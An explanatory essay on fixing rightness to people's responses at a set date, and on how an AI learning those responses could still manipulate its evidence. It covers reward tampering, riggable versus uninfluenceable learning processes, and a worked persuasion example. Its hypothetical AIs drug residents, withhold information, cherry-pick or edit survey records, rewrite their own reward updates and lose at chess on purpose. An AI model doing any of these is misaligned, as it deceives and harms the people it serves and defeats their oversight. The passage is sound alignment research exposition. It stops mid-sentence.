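# Manipulating the evidence about rightness when rightness itself is fixed

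## What does it mean to fix what is right, and why do it for an AI?

Response-dependent accounts of morality are theories on which an act is right because certain people would respond to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Philosophers have offered similar accounts of colour, on which a thing is red if it would look red to normal observers in ordinary daylight. In ethics the response is usually approval or disapproval. These accounts are attractive partly because they explain morality through human attitudes without making every passing opinion correct.

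The idea also looks like a convenient way to instruct an AI. Nobody can write down everything that matters to people, but a designer might hope to tell an AI to do whatever people would approve of. However, a powerful AI can change what people would approve of by changing the people. One remedy is rigidification, which philosophers devised for another purpose. It ties the word "right" to the responses of people as they actually are at a chosen date. An AI that follows a rigidified definition cannot make an act right by altering people afterwards. But it still has to find out what those responses were, and much of its information comes from people it can influence.

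### The simple scheme, and how to cheat it

Under this scheme, act X is right if and only if people B would approve of X in conditions C. Peter Vallentyne (1995) gives the version for wrongness in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, on which an act is wrong if any being of sort B who considered it under conditions C would disapprove. B might be the members of one society or all living humans. C might require them to be calm and to know the relevant facts. Because rightness depends on how people would react in conditions C, not on how they react today, a whole society can be mistaken about an act.

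It can also leave gaps. If half of B would approve of a policy and half would disapprove, the policy is neither permissible nor impermissible under the account. Vallentyne is willing to accept a small middle category but concedes that a large one would make the account implausible.

Now suppose the residents of a valley would, when calm and well informed, disapprove of flooding it for a reservoir. An AI runs the region's water supply, with instructions to do what the residents would approve of. Flooding the valley is by far the easiest plan. The AI could look for another site, or it could put a drug in the drinking water that dulls people's attachment to places. If it uses the drug, a month later the residents sincerely approve of the flooding, with all the facts in front of them. They may even know about the drug and no longer mind it. Conditions C did not prevent this, because the AI left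 them alone and changed B.

The drugging itself was wrong, judged by the residents as they were that morning. But an AI that tries to perform as many right acts as it can over a century still gains by it, because that one wrong act lets it perform thousands more right ones later.

Vallentyne discusses a closely related case, which he calls "depraved reactions". In a world with different laws of nature, or after some mutation, or under atmospheric conditions that affect character, people might approve of torture for fun. An account that bases permissibility on the responses of the people living at the time would then have to count torture for fun as permissible there, which he thinks is crazy. It helps somewhat to idealize these people by asking how they would respond if they were fully informed, fully rational and benevolent. But as long as the idealization is only partial, the answer still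 depends partly on their actual dispositions and can change with them. Vallentyne uses these worlds as remote possibilities to test a definition, but a capable AI might have a reason to bring one about.

### The programmer who wants iron

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, described that reason in his 2008 blog post *Morality as Fixed Computation*. In it, a programmer tries to build an AI on the principle "Do what I want", and succeeds well enough that the AI scores outcomes by how well what exists matches what the programmer wants. If the programmer weakly desires X and 20 units of X exist, the outcome scores 20. If he strongly desires Y and 30 units of Y exist, it scores 60. Units of something he doesn't want score nothing. At the start the programmer wants X only weakly, and X is hard to get, so the AI's best plan is to alter him until he strongly wants something easy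 to make, and then make a great deal of it. Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms, which are very stable.

He goes through the obvious patches and finds that none of them holds:

- The designer can make the AI indifferent to how strongly the programmer wants things, or put a ceiling on the score. The AI then still gains by making him want something that it can supply with near certainty.
- The designer can forbid the AI to modify the programmer. Talking to people modifies them, so the AI can no longer talk to him.
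- The designer can forbid particular kinds of modification. The AI then has a motive to search for the kinds that the designer forgot.

He argues that the scoring rule is wrong from the start, because people don't think a future is good just because the people in it want what they have. If they did, they would volunteer to have their desires rewritten. One commenter objected that people who take up ascetic philosophies do this. Another replied that ascetics change what they want as a means and leave their ultimate values alone. That seems right for many ascetics, though perhaps not all, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people don't accept *every* such rewriting as an improvement.

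Yudkowsky then compares two calculators on which someone presses "2", "+" and "3". The first answers the question "What is 2 + 3?", so only 5 is correct. The second answers the question "What does this calculator output when you press '2', '+' and '3'?", so any output is correct. Human moral thinking, he argues, resembles the first calculator, because people ask how to keep their friends from harm or how everyone can have more fun, and they can get the answer wrong. An AI that aims at "whatever the programmer wants" resembles the second. The water company's AI does too, because its own conduct helps determine which answer counts as correct.

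### Tying "right" to people as they actually are

Rigidification turns the second kind of question into the first. It uses an idea from the philosophy of language, the rigid designator. Saul Kripke coined the term for an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists, and never picks out anything else. A possible world is a complete way things might have gone.

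The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* presents Kripke's standard example, the planet Venus. "Hesperus" is an old name for Venus as people saw it in the evening, and "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" also describes Venus. If cosmic dust had hidden Venus, the description would have picked out Mars, but "Hesperus" would still have referred to Venus. What the description picks out can also change over time, as when a passing comet outshines Venus, while "Hesperus" continues to refer to Venus.

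A description can be made to behave like a name by adding a reference to the actual world, as in "the object that is *actually* brightest in the evening sky". This phrase refers to whichever object fits the description in our world, and it still refers to that object when we consider worlds where the object is dim.

In ethics, the response-dependent scheme uses the same word, "actually". An act is right if and only if people, with the dispositions they actually have, would approve of it in conditions C. For an AI, the definition also needs a date. Philosophers usually worry about people who might have been different, but the designer worries about real people who will become different. Residents who are drugged next month are still actual people, so the word "actually" doesn't exclude their responses. The definition therefore has to refer to the dispositions human beings actually have on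 a particular date, say the first of January of some year. These dispositions are the *fixed responses*.

In the valley example, the AI drugs the water, and the residents come to approve of the flooding. Under the definition, whether the flooding is right still depends on how the people of the first of January would respond to it. They would disapprove, so the flooding remains wrong even though the residents now approve.

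The date at which the dispositions are fixed must also remain the one the designer chose. Vallentyne notes that on some rigid accounts each speaker's claim refers to the dispositions in that speaker's own society at the time of speaking, just as "now" refers to the moment when someone says it. A machine that reread its instruction every morning and took "actual" to mean "as of this morning" would have the same problem as in the case of the drugged residents. Vallentyne mentions that an account can avoid this by privileging one original occasion of use and having all later uses refer back to it.

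The standard stays constant, but its verdicts can still vary with circumstances. The philosopher Jeremy Koons (2003), in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False*, points out that good-natured teasing may be fine with a thick-skinned friend and cruel with a sensitive one, though the same rule against cruelty covers both. So people's later needs and feelings still matter to a rigidified AI, because they are among the facts that the fixed responses are responses to.

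A harder question is whether anyone should want to fix the standard. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether the AI should take its reading of human values once, at the start, or keep recalibrating as humanity changes. Continual recalibration brings back the problem with the second calculator. A single reading has a different risk, also raised in that discussion. A person born in 1800 who refused to listen to any later moral argument would never have considered the arguments against slavery. Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008), written shortly before the calculator example, contains a partial answer. He identifies rightness with a large computation that nobody can write out, and he includes in it the moral arguments that would sway a person who heard them. Similarly, a designer can add "after hearing the best arguments" to conditions C. The people of 1800 might then condemn slavery,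 if argument could have persuaded them. The definition would still exclude any change in their moral views that no argument could have produced, whether that change was progress or damage.

### Does fixing rightness make it objective?

Vallentyne answers yes, and in a stronger sense than defenders of these accounts usually intend. He argues that rigid accounts are response-dependent only in their wording. By analogy, people can pick out water as the clear stuff that we drink and that flows in rivers. If they use that description rigidly, the word "water" refers to a chemical structure, H₂O, which has no necessary connection with drinking or rivers. Likewise, human disapproval picks out some feature of acts, such as failing to maximize happiness, and wrongness is that feature. Acts with that feature are still wrong in a world whose inhabitants cheer at them.

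His argument rests on three assumptions. The first is that people respond to features of the acts themselves, so that some features are enough, given the laws of nature, to evoke disapproval. The second is that several such features can combine into one. If lying and inflicting pain each provoke disapproval, for example, then "being a lie or an infliction of pain" is also an attribute of acts. The third is that two attributes that necessarily occur together are the same attribute. He admits that the second and third hold on his chosen understanding of "attribute" but fail on some others. A reader who rejects the third can deny that wrongness *is* the underlying feature. This hardly matters for an AI, because the designer only wanted to ensure that no change in people after the date would separate the two, and none can if they necessarily occur together.

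David Lewis was less impressed with the move. His *Dispositional theories of value* (1989, reprinted 1999) defines a value as something we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value. (In the same symposium, Michael Smith (1989) offered a parallel theory of rightness, which he thought was best derived from a theory of value like Lewis's.) Human psychology could have been different, and people might have been disposed to value "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". Lewis asked whether those things would then have been values. He noted that one can rigidify the definition, so that only what we are *actually* disposed to value counts. But he thought, in a remark Koons quotes, that this trick seems "more to hinder the expression of our worry than to make it go away".

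Vallentyne nevertheless lists Lewis among the defenders of rigid accounts. Lewis's introduction helps to explain how he could be described both ways. He writes that his theory does not quite imply that different dispositions would have made different things valuable, but that "it comes too close for comfort". The rigid reading was available to him, but he did not think it helped much.

Koons does not go into Lewis's reasons, but one remaining worry is that the lovers of seasickness could rigidify too. They would use "valuable" to refer to what *they* are actually disposed to value, and by their own definition they would be as correct as anyone else. Rigidifying gives no reason to prefer one starting point to another. This is a serious complaint against a theory of what morality is, but a weaker one against a design for an AI, where the purpose of fixing a date is to stop the AI from changing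 what counts as right by changing what people value. The designer must still choose the date well, because a definition that refers to people whom an AI has already drugged will lock in the drug's effects.

Koons has an objection of his own that still applies when rightness is fixed. He doubts that even actual people's responses would converge under ideal conditions, because moral commitments shape dispositions. Someone committed to animal rights may condemn the painless killing of animals for food however long they reflect, and someone else may not. Koons calls the opposing view "the myth of the innocent disposition". If he is right, Vallentyne's middle category could be large, and an AI that consulted the fixed responses would often find no single verdict. Rigidification doesn't solve this, since people can already disagree on the date when their responses are fixed.

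### The target and the evidence

Later sections use some terms from machine learning. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the AI does after each possible history of actions and observations. A *reward function* scores each possible course of events; here it serves as a hypothesis about what is right. The AI's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives to these hypotheses before it observes anything, and its *posterior* is the set it holds afterwards.

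Suppose one reward function scores flooding the valley at −10, on the hypothesis that the fixed responses condemn it, and another scores it at +10, on the hypothesis that they welcome it. The AI's prior is 70 per cent for the first hypothesis and 30 per cent for the second, so the expected score of flooding is −4. The AI asks a resident, who says that she would welcome the reservoir. It takes this answer to be twice as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. By Bayes's rule, the odds go from 70:30 to 70:60, or about 54 to 46 per cent, and the expected score rises to about −0.8. A second resident, whom the AI treats as an independent witness, gives the same answer. The odds become 70:120, the expected score rises to about +2.6, and the AI floods the valley.

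The fixed responses did not change between the first interview and the second. They are the *target*, the fact that the AI is meant to act on. The *evidence* is whatever the AI observes that bears on that fact, such as the two residents' answers. Yudkowsky's story about calculators has the same division. The first calculator wants to build an AI that will answer its question, but it cannot access its own transistors or print the question out, so the AI has to examine the calculator to work out what the question is. Rigidification settles which question the AI should answer, but the AI must still learn that question from people who keep talking and changing after the date, sometimes because of what the AI does to them.

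## If rightness cannot be changed, what can the AI still change?

It can change its evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. The fixed responses settle what is right.
2. The AI cannot observe the fixed responses directly.
3. It infers them from what people now say and do.
4. It can affect what people now say and do.
5. So it can affect its evidence about what is right without affecting what is right.

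The conclusion is only about what the AI can do. Whether the AI expects to gain by doing it depends on how it learns. But the premises need checking first, because a designer who could make one of them false would have much less to worry about.

### Do the premises hold?

Premise 1 is true by definition for an AI that really does follow the rigidified account, but it is harder to tell whether a given AI follows it. Developers often train AI systems with rewards, and a reward is ambiguous. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an agent that receives a large reward when something about the world satisfies the people in charge, and that must work out what satisfied them. The agent may conclude that it was the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because the reward arrived each time they were satisfied.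 Similarly, an AI that received approval for right acts might come to aim at the approval, which would give it a reason to drug the residents after all. So premise 1 assumes that the designers have already solved a difficult problem: making the AI aim at the fixed responses and not at some signal of them. The argument is about what can go wrong even when that problem is solved.

Premise 2 holds because the fixed responses are dispositions, and a disposition is a fact about what someone would do. A glass can be fragile without anyone ever dropping it. Likewise, the residents of the valley had dispositions on the first of January towards plans that nobody showed them that day, let alone with all the facts and time to think. Even if someone had shown them the plans, an onlooker would still have had to interpret the result, because Vallentyne counts only responses to the act itself. A resident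 who votes against the reservoir because the village hall is freezing is responding to the hall, but her vote looks the same as any other vote against the reservoir.

The designers might try to avoid this by giving the AI a written list of the residents' values. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) explain why a written objective doesn't remove the need for inference. A designer usually writes a reward function with particular training scenarios in mind and makes sure that it leads to good behaviour in those. The same function can lead to bad behaviour when the AI meets a new kind of terrain. They propose that the AI should treat the written function as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the scenarios it was written for. A list of the residents' values would likewise be good evidence about the fixed responses, but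 the AI would still have to work out what the list implied for cases its writers never considered.

Premise 3 is the easiest to attack, because of the word "now". Instead of asking living people, the AI could learn from the enormous number of letters, votes, court judgments and shopping receipts that people had already left behind by the first of January. Later persuasion can't alter those records.

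Brain data might do better still. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, once proposed an extreme version of this idea. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post that criticises the proposal, describes a designer who makes a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is the utility function, or scoring of outcomes, that the brain comes up with. The post compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which picks out one exact number even though that number is very hard to compute. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that, as far as he knew, nobody had previously specified precisely a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think that he had an adequate solution to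 the problem of controlling AI.

This reply shows that premise 3 is not a necessary truth. An AI cannot have influenced a document or brain scan that people made before they switched the AI on. If it learned only from such records and could not tamper with them, the argument would fail.

However, records mostly cover the questions that people considered. The archive might contain ten thousand opinions about reservoirs and none about whatever the AI proposes forty years later. The AI would have to extrapolate, and the obvious way to check an extrapolation about human values is to ask a human. A brain scan covers more, because the physical state of a brain underlies all of its owner's dispositions, including those that nobody ever tested. But someone has to establish which patterns in the scan amount to moral disapproval, usually by comparing scans with what people say and do. An AI might also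 become very good at persuading people long before it could simulate even one brain through centuries of reflection. In the meantime it would have to rely on evidence that is easier to obtain, most of it from living people.

Premise 3 therefore needs a small amendment. The AI infers the fixed responses from what people now say and do, or from records, which it needs present-day people to interpret and might be able to alter. Designers may be able to freeze the records well enough to close part of this gap, but they have to do this separately, because fixing the definition does not protect the records.

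Premise 4 is hard to deny because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, even talking to people modifies them. *REALab* (Kumar et al., 2020) cites a long experimental literature on how easily outside influences shift the preferences people state. Stated preferences can also differ a good deal from those that people's choices reveal, and the underlying preferences are themselves malleable. The paper also cites work from 2013 in which recommendation algorithms significantly influenced how much users said they enjoyed films and jokes. It is more cautious about whether such algorithms polarise people politically, where experimental results are limited.

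A learner can affect people's answers even without trying to persuade anyone. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) recruited online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow goal as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. The participants rated each of the dog's steps on a slider. Some dogs behaved badly in the earlier rounds, while others did better, for instance by avoiding the green cells but taking a detour. In the final round, people who had watched a bad dog tended to rate the first step positively, while the rest tended to rate it negatively.

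The effect was uneven. After bad behaviour, the median rating was 24 but the mean was only 9.8, so some people must have disliked the step quite strongly. Still, the result suggests that people grade a learner partly against its own past. An AI could exploit this by behaving badly for a while and then improving, even if every rating it received was sincere.

### From the fixed responses to the AI's data

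The fixed responses reach the AI by a chain of causes:

fixed responses → present dispositions → judgements → reports → the AI's data

A resident who loved the valley on the first of January probably still loves it in June, so her present dispositions resemble her fixed ones. When she hears about the reservoir, she forms a judgement from her present dispositions and what she knows about the plan. If someone asks her, she reports the judgement more or less faithfully, and the AI stores her report.

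*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams of this kind to work out what an agent could have a reason to influence. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. In the valley, no arrow runs from the AI's actions to the fixed responses, because the date has passed. But the AI can interfere at each of the chain's four links and so affect everything after the responses, including the data at the end, which determine what the AI does next.

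The AI can still change the residents' dispositions, for example by drugging their drinking water. The fixed responses stay the same, but the residents' present dispositions are no longer a good guide to those responses.

**Controlling information.** The AI leaves the residents' attachments alone but sends them the engineers' report without the map showing that the water would cover the cemetery. They judge the plan by their unchanged values and think it sounds fine. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example, in which an algorithm asks a user for a secret password and gains indirectly when the user types it correctly. The algorithm therefore has an incentive to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it. The user's correct answer is then no longer evidence that he already knew the password.

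**The AI can choose whom to ask, or how to ask.** It can interview tenants who plan to move away and skip the farmers, or it can ask everyone, "Do you support a secure water supply?" *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes agents that avoid a question altogether, or word it so as to get a different answer. The 2020 paper gives the example of a child who can't decide between banking and medicine and will do whatever the first parent she asks tells her. If she knows that her mother will say banking and her father will say medicine, and that banking offers easier rewards, she can get the answer she prefers by asking her mother. Neither parent has to lie or change their mind. An AI with a fixed target has the same sort of choice about whom to ask, but the answer settles only what the AI believes, whereas for the child it also settles which career she should pursue.

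The AI can alter records. For example, it can enter a yes in the file when a resident says no. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, including corrections to its reward function, and works out how to write its own update.

Of the four interferences, only the drug changes anyone's moral sensibility. An AI that perfectly obeyed a rule against changing what people care about could therefore still withhold the map, skip the farmers and edit the file. Similarly, rigidification stops the drug from making the flooding right, but it was never meant to deal with bad surveys, which can mislead an AI under almost any definition of rightness.

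The drug is worse in one respect, though. If the AI has edited the file, someone can ask the residents again, and if it has hidden the map, someone can show it to them. Once it has drugged everyone, asking again doesn't help, because the people who could have corrected the mistake no longer see one.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI is considering a policy X, such as building a dam in the next valley. Let H be the hypothesis that the fixed responses favour X. The AI initially gives H a probability of 0.5. Doing X scores +10 if H is true and −10 if H is false, while refraining scores 0. On the prior alone, doing X has an expected score of 0, the same as refraining.

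The AI can consult one person before it decides. An undisturbed person says yes with probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. By Bayes's rule, a yes raises the probability of H to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and a no lowers it to 0.2. After a yes, doing X is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. After a no it is worth −6, so the AI refrains and scores 0. The two answers are equally likely at the outset, so honest asking is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.

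The AI could also talk the person round first. A persuaded person says yes with probability 0.95, whether or not H is true. Now take a naive learner, which can predict that its persuasion will work but interprets the answer as if it came from an undisturbed person. It expects to end up at 0.8 with probability 0.95 and at 0.2 with probability 0.05, so its expected posterior is

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.

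By its own reckoning, persuading is worth 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 5.7. That is more than 3, so it persuades.

The persuaded person's answer contains no information about H, so H is exactly as likely to be true as before. In the 95 per cent of cases where the AI hears a yes and does X, it scores +10 half the time and −10 half the time, for an average of 0. In the remaining cases it refrains and scores 0. Persuading therefore has an average score of 0, and the naive learner, which wrongly expected 5.7, has given up an option that averages 3.

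| | Chance of a yes | Naive learner's expected posterior | Apparent worth to the naive learner | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Persuade, then ask | 0.95 | 0.77 | 5.7 | 0 |

The naive learner favours yeses here because a yes gives it a reason to act, and acting is the only way to score above 0. It doesn't need to prefer yeses for their own sake. If persuasion made the person say no with probability 0.95, the learner would value it at only 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 and wouldn't use it.

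An AI can forecast the effect of its persuasion well and still ignore that effect when it interprets the answer, because the forecast and the interpretation can come from different sources. The AI sees the answers, so it can learn from experience that people say yes 95 per cent of the time after it has talked to them. But it never sees whether H is true, so it cannot learn from experience how often they say yes when H is *false*. Everitt and colleagues make this point about the likelihood model, which is the AI's assumption about how probable each answer is, given what is right and what the AI has done. In their framework, the AI cannot learn this model from data because it never observes the intended reward, so the designer has to specify it. A designer who chose 0.8 and 0.2 with uninfluenced people in mind, and did not provide separately for persuaded ones, would have built the naive learner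 without intending to.

Becoming more skilled at persuasion doesn't fix this. If the AI's success rate rises from 95 to 99 per cent, persuading looks worth 5.94. In this example, any success rate above 50 per cent makes persuasion look better than honest asking.

A learner that accounts for the effect of its own persuasion behaves differently. A persuaded person says yes with probability 0.95 whether or not H is true, so either answer leaves the learner's probability of H at 0.5. The learner therefore values persuasion at 0 and honest asking at 3, and it asks honestly without needing a rule against manipulation. Everitt and colleagues use their diagrams to reach a matching result for the case where an observation matters to the agent only through the agent's own later choices. Such an agent can have a reason to influence the observation only if doing so makes it more informative about the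 fact behind it. Persuasion here makes the answer less informative, so the agent has no reason to use it.

The expected posteriors also differ. A learner that interprets its evidence correctly expects its confidence in H to stay the same on average, whatever it plans to do. If it expected to become more confident, it should be more confident now. This is called the martingale property, and Armstrong and colleagues derive it for learning processes that the agent cannot push towards one conclusion, which they call unriggable. The naive learner violates this property because it believes H to degree 0.5 but predicts that, after a little conversation, it will believe H to degree 0.77 on average.

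The learner that allows for persuasion can behave well here even if its numbers are somewhat wrong. It will persuade only if it expects persuading to be worth more than 3, which requires a persuaded yes to raise its probability of H above about 0.66. For that, it would have to think a persuaded yes is more than about 1.9 times as likely when H is true as when H is false. The correct ratio is 1, and the naive learner uses 4. The margin for error shrinks when asking honestly lowers the payoff. If a proper survey lowers the payoff by 2 and persuasion doesn't lower it at all, honest asking is worth only 1, and the AI will persuade if it thinks a persuaded yes is even 1.3 times as likely when H is true.

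## When can an AI profit from steering what it learns?

The naive learner expected to gain by persuading people because persuasion would, on average, raise its confidence that building the dam was right. Many other ways of learning have this defect, and some that lack it have a subtler one. Armstrong and colleagues developed a general way to tell these ways of learning apart. They study an AI that learns its reward function while pursuing it, so it can affect the evidence it is still learning from.

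### The parts of the model

On each of a fixed number of turns, the AI takes an action and receives an observation. A *history* is the record of these actions and observations, and a complete history covers all the turns. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation, given the history so far and the AI's latest action. In one environment, for example, a resident who hears about the reservoir says no nine times in ten. The AI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over environments and updates it by Bayes's rule.

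The *learning process* is the rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history. Armstrong and colleagues write P(R | h, ρ) for the probability that the learning process ρ gives to the reward function R after the history h. They put no further conditions on ρ, so it includes many processes that nobody would ordinarily call learning. *learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post introducing their paper, describes a coin that someone has flipped and left on a rock. Suppose an AI will follow one reward function if the coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. The AI can look at the coin, or it can set the coin to heads. Either way, it starts at 50 per cent, makes an observation, and ends up certain.

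The AI then chooses the policy it expects to score best. It scores each complete history by the reward functions it will have learned by the end of that history, weighted by their probabilities. So if heads stands for an easier reward function, the AI might set the coin to heads to raise its expected score.

### Learning a fact that is already settled

Looking at the coin is learning because the coin had landed before the AI arrived. An early post, *uninfluenceable agents*, described the ideal as a process whose outcome depends only on an outside fact that the agent has no control over. The 2020 paper turns this into an equation. A learning process ρ is *uninfluenceable*, given a prior ξ, if there is a map η from environments to reward functions such that, for every complete history h and every reward function R,

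P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. The factor P(μ | h, ξ) is the AI's posterior probability of being in environment μ. The factor P(R | η, μ) is the probability that R is the correct reward function if the AI is in μ. So the AI works out which environment it is probably in, looks up what each one implies about the reward function, and averages. Its actions can teach it more or less about its environment, but they can't change what an environment implies.

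Rigidification provides such a map. It takes any full description of how the world might have been on the first of January, including everyone's dispositions, and returns the reward function that scores acts by those people's responses in conditions C. The AI doesn't know which description is true, but it can no longer affect which one is true.

However, the designer also has to make the AI run a process that comes from this map, which even a perfectly rigid definition doesn't guarantee. Suppose the AI's code counts the flooding as right whenever the latest survey shows a majority in favour. The designer may have meant this as a convenient way to estimate the fixed responses, but the AI will act as though the survey settled the question. There may be no map from environments to reward functions, rigid or otherwise, that would produce the probabilities it ends up with. The danger for a rigidified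 AI is that the process it runs depends partly on its own actions, even though rightness depends only on the facts.

An environment in this model consists only of probabilities of observations. The AI could observe exactly the same things in two worlds, whatever it did, even if the worlds had different fixed responses, for instance to a plan that nobody will ever discuss. The map can't return a single reward function for both, so the definition lets it return probabilities instead. Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020) relates this to the framework of Everitt and colleagues, which includes the user's intended reward function as a separate hidden variable. He concludes that his environment and map together serve the same purpose as their environment and hidden variable, but divide the information differently.

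*Learning and manipulating learning* argues that observable facts alone never establish what people prefer, so someone must also supply assumptions that map the facts to a reward function. A response-dependent account is one such assumption, but somebody still has to turn "would approve in conditions C" into a map that a machine can use. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent".

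### A weaker condition about averages

It can be hard to find the map, or to prove that there isn't one. A weaker condition is easier to state because it involves only averages. One can average reward functions like any other scores, as the AI in the valley did when it put the expected score of flooding at −4. Let e(h) be the average reward function after the complete history h:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) × R,

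where the sum runs over all reward functions. Now let g be the history so far and π a policy. A learning process is *unriggable* if, for every g, the expected reward function

Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) × e(h),

summed over all complete histories h, is the same for every policy π. Otherwise the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. This follows because the AI's probabilities for the environments satisfy the martingale property, which the naive learner violated. If η converts environments into reward functions the same way every time, the average reward function must stay the same too.

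Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a version of this condition, adapted from Armstrong's earlier principle of "conservation of expected ethics". They require that the AI's expected posterior for each candidate utility function equal its prior. The AI can still learn under this condition, which they explain with the example of a fridge. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change someone's belief about whether there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should. If he looks while holding a picture of milk in front of his eyes, he can predict which way his belief will move, and the condition fails.

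Their agent can detect such cases because it forecasts its reward in two ways. If a chess program plans to rig its own sensor, it forecasts a perfect reward with near certainty from its model of the world, but finds that reward much less likely based on its beliefs about which positions win. The naive learner had the same mismatch between how it forecast a yes and how it interpreted one.

An AI with an unriggable learning process can still decide how much to learn. In the coin example, if the AI looks, it will become certain of one reward function, and the variance of its final belief in heads will be 0. If it doesn't look, it will stay at 50 per cent, and the variance will be 1/4. Its final belief in heads averages one half in both cases. Setting the coin to heads moves that average to 1, which makes the process riggable.

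### One rule and three priors

The same rule can be riggable for one AI and harmless for another, because the definitions also depend on the prior. Armstrong and colleagues show this with the child who accepts the first career that a parent names. In the simplest version, she acts only once, by asking either her mother or her father. She scores 10 if she ends up with the banker reward function and 1 if she ends up with the doctor reward function. The three cases differ only in what she expects her parents to say.

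| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents decided independently, each by an even chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

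If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they both favour, and their daughter can learn it by asking either of them. If she knows that they disagree, she can pick her own career, as in the earlier version of the example.

With independent parents, neither question makes "banker" more likely, so the child can't push the result in either direction. But no map from environments to careers could generate her rule. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child hears "banker" from her mother, she still thinks this environment possible and is certain that banking is correct, so the map would have to assign banking to it. If she hears "doctor" from her father, she also thinks this environment possible, but the map would then have to assign medicine to it, and it can assign only one career to each environment.

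Now suppose that an AI takes the first resident it asks as the final authority on the flooding, and that a farmer would say no and a tenant would say yes. The AI's choice of whom to visit doesn't affect the content of the fixed responses. Yet the AI would become certain that the flooding is wrong if it visited the farmer, and certain that it is right if it visited the tenant. So its process can't be tracking the fixed responses, even if the AI has no idea beforehand what either resident will say.

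That ignorance is unlikely to last. In a later post, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, the child finds a parent's diary and reads that her mother leans towards banking. The two questions are then no longer equally likely to get the answer "banker", so the process becomes riggable. If the parents had agreed beforehand, she would have learned about both of them from the diary, and the process would have remained unriggable. An AI that reads the farmer's letters to the local newspaper is in the same position as the child who read the diary. A capable AI picks up such information all the time, so a process that is unriggable only because the AI is ignorant gives little protection.

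### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can also go badly wrong while the AI remains ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues describe an AI about to play chess. Someone flips a coin. If it lands heads, the AI plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the AI plays black and its reward function gives 1 if white doesn't win. Before the flip, the AI can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play.

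The chance of ending up with the white reward function is one half whether or not the AI makes the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the AI gains by losing, and losing to a competent opponent is much easier than beating one. It therefore makes the swap and loses on purpose.

The trick works because the AI's side and its reward function depend on the same coin. The swap doesn't change the overall probability of each reward function, but it reverses which side each one goes with. In a comment on Armstrong's post comparing the two frameworks, Ryan Carey used the language of medical trials to guess how unriggability differs from uninfluenceability. A drug that raises blood pressure in half of the patients and lowers it equally in the rest has no average effect, but it affects every patient. Unriggability would then rule out an average effect on the reward function, while uninfluenceability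 would rule out an effect in any individual case.

Suppose an AI serves the valley, and the residents' fixed responses favour releasing more water into the river during a drought and less during a flood. The AI thinks a drought and a flood are equally likely next year, and it will take its instructions from a form that the residents fill in at the time. This year it can swap the labels "more" and "less" on the form. The two instructions would still be equally likely, so its expected conclusion about what is right wouldn't change. But it would conclude that less water is right in a drought and more is right in a flood, and the weather would bring about most of either result by itself.

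The word "uninfluenceable" can cause confusion. Everitt and colleagues (2021) credit the term to Armstrong and colleagues but explain it as the condition that the learning process has the same expected output whatever the agent does. That is the condition for being *unriggable*, and the chess player satisfies it. This doesn't affect their argument, because the designs they present as uninfluenceable also meet the stricter condition. But a reader who took their explanation as the definition would have to count the chess player as uninfluenceable.

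### Why the two conditions nearly coincide

The 2020 paper also proves a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process, perhaps with a larger set of environments and a new prior. The new process gives every observation the same probability as the original and has the same average reward function after every complete history. The AI's choices depend only on these probabilities and averages, so it would behave the same way under both processes.

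*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains the result with a ghost that already has an opinion about the child's career and will possess whichever parent she asks. To the child, each parent will say "banker" with probability one half, just as when the parents had decided independently. She hears only one answer, so she can't tell the two stories apart. But in the ghost story, the answer depends on a single fact, the ghost's opinion, and she learns it by asking either parent.

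The general proof needs no ghost, but it does need some peculiar reward functions. Let B be the banker function and D the doctor function. For the independent parents, the construction assigns

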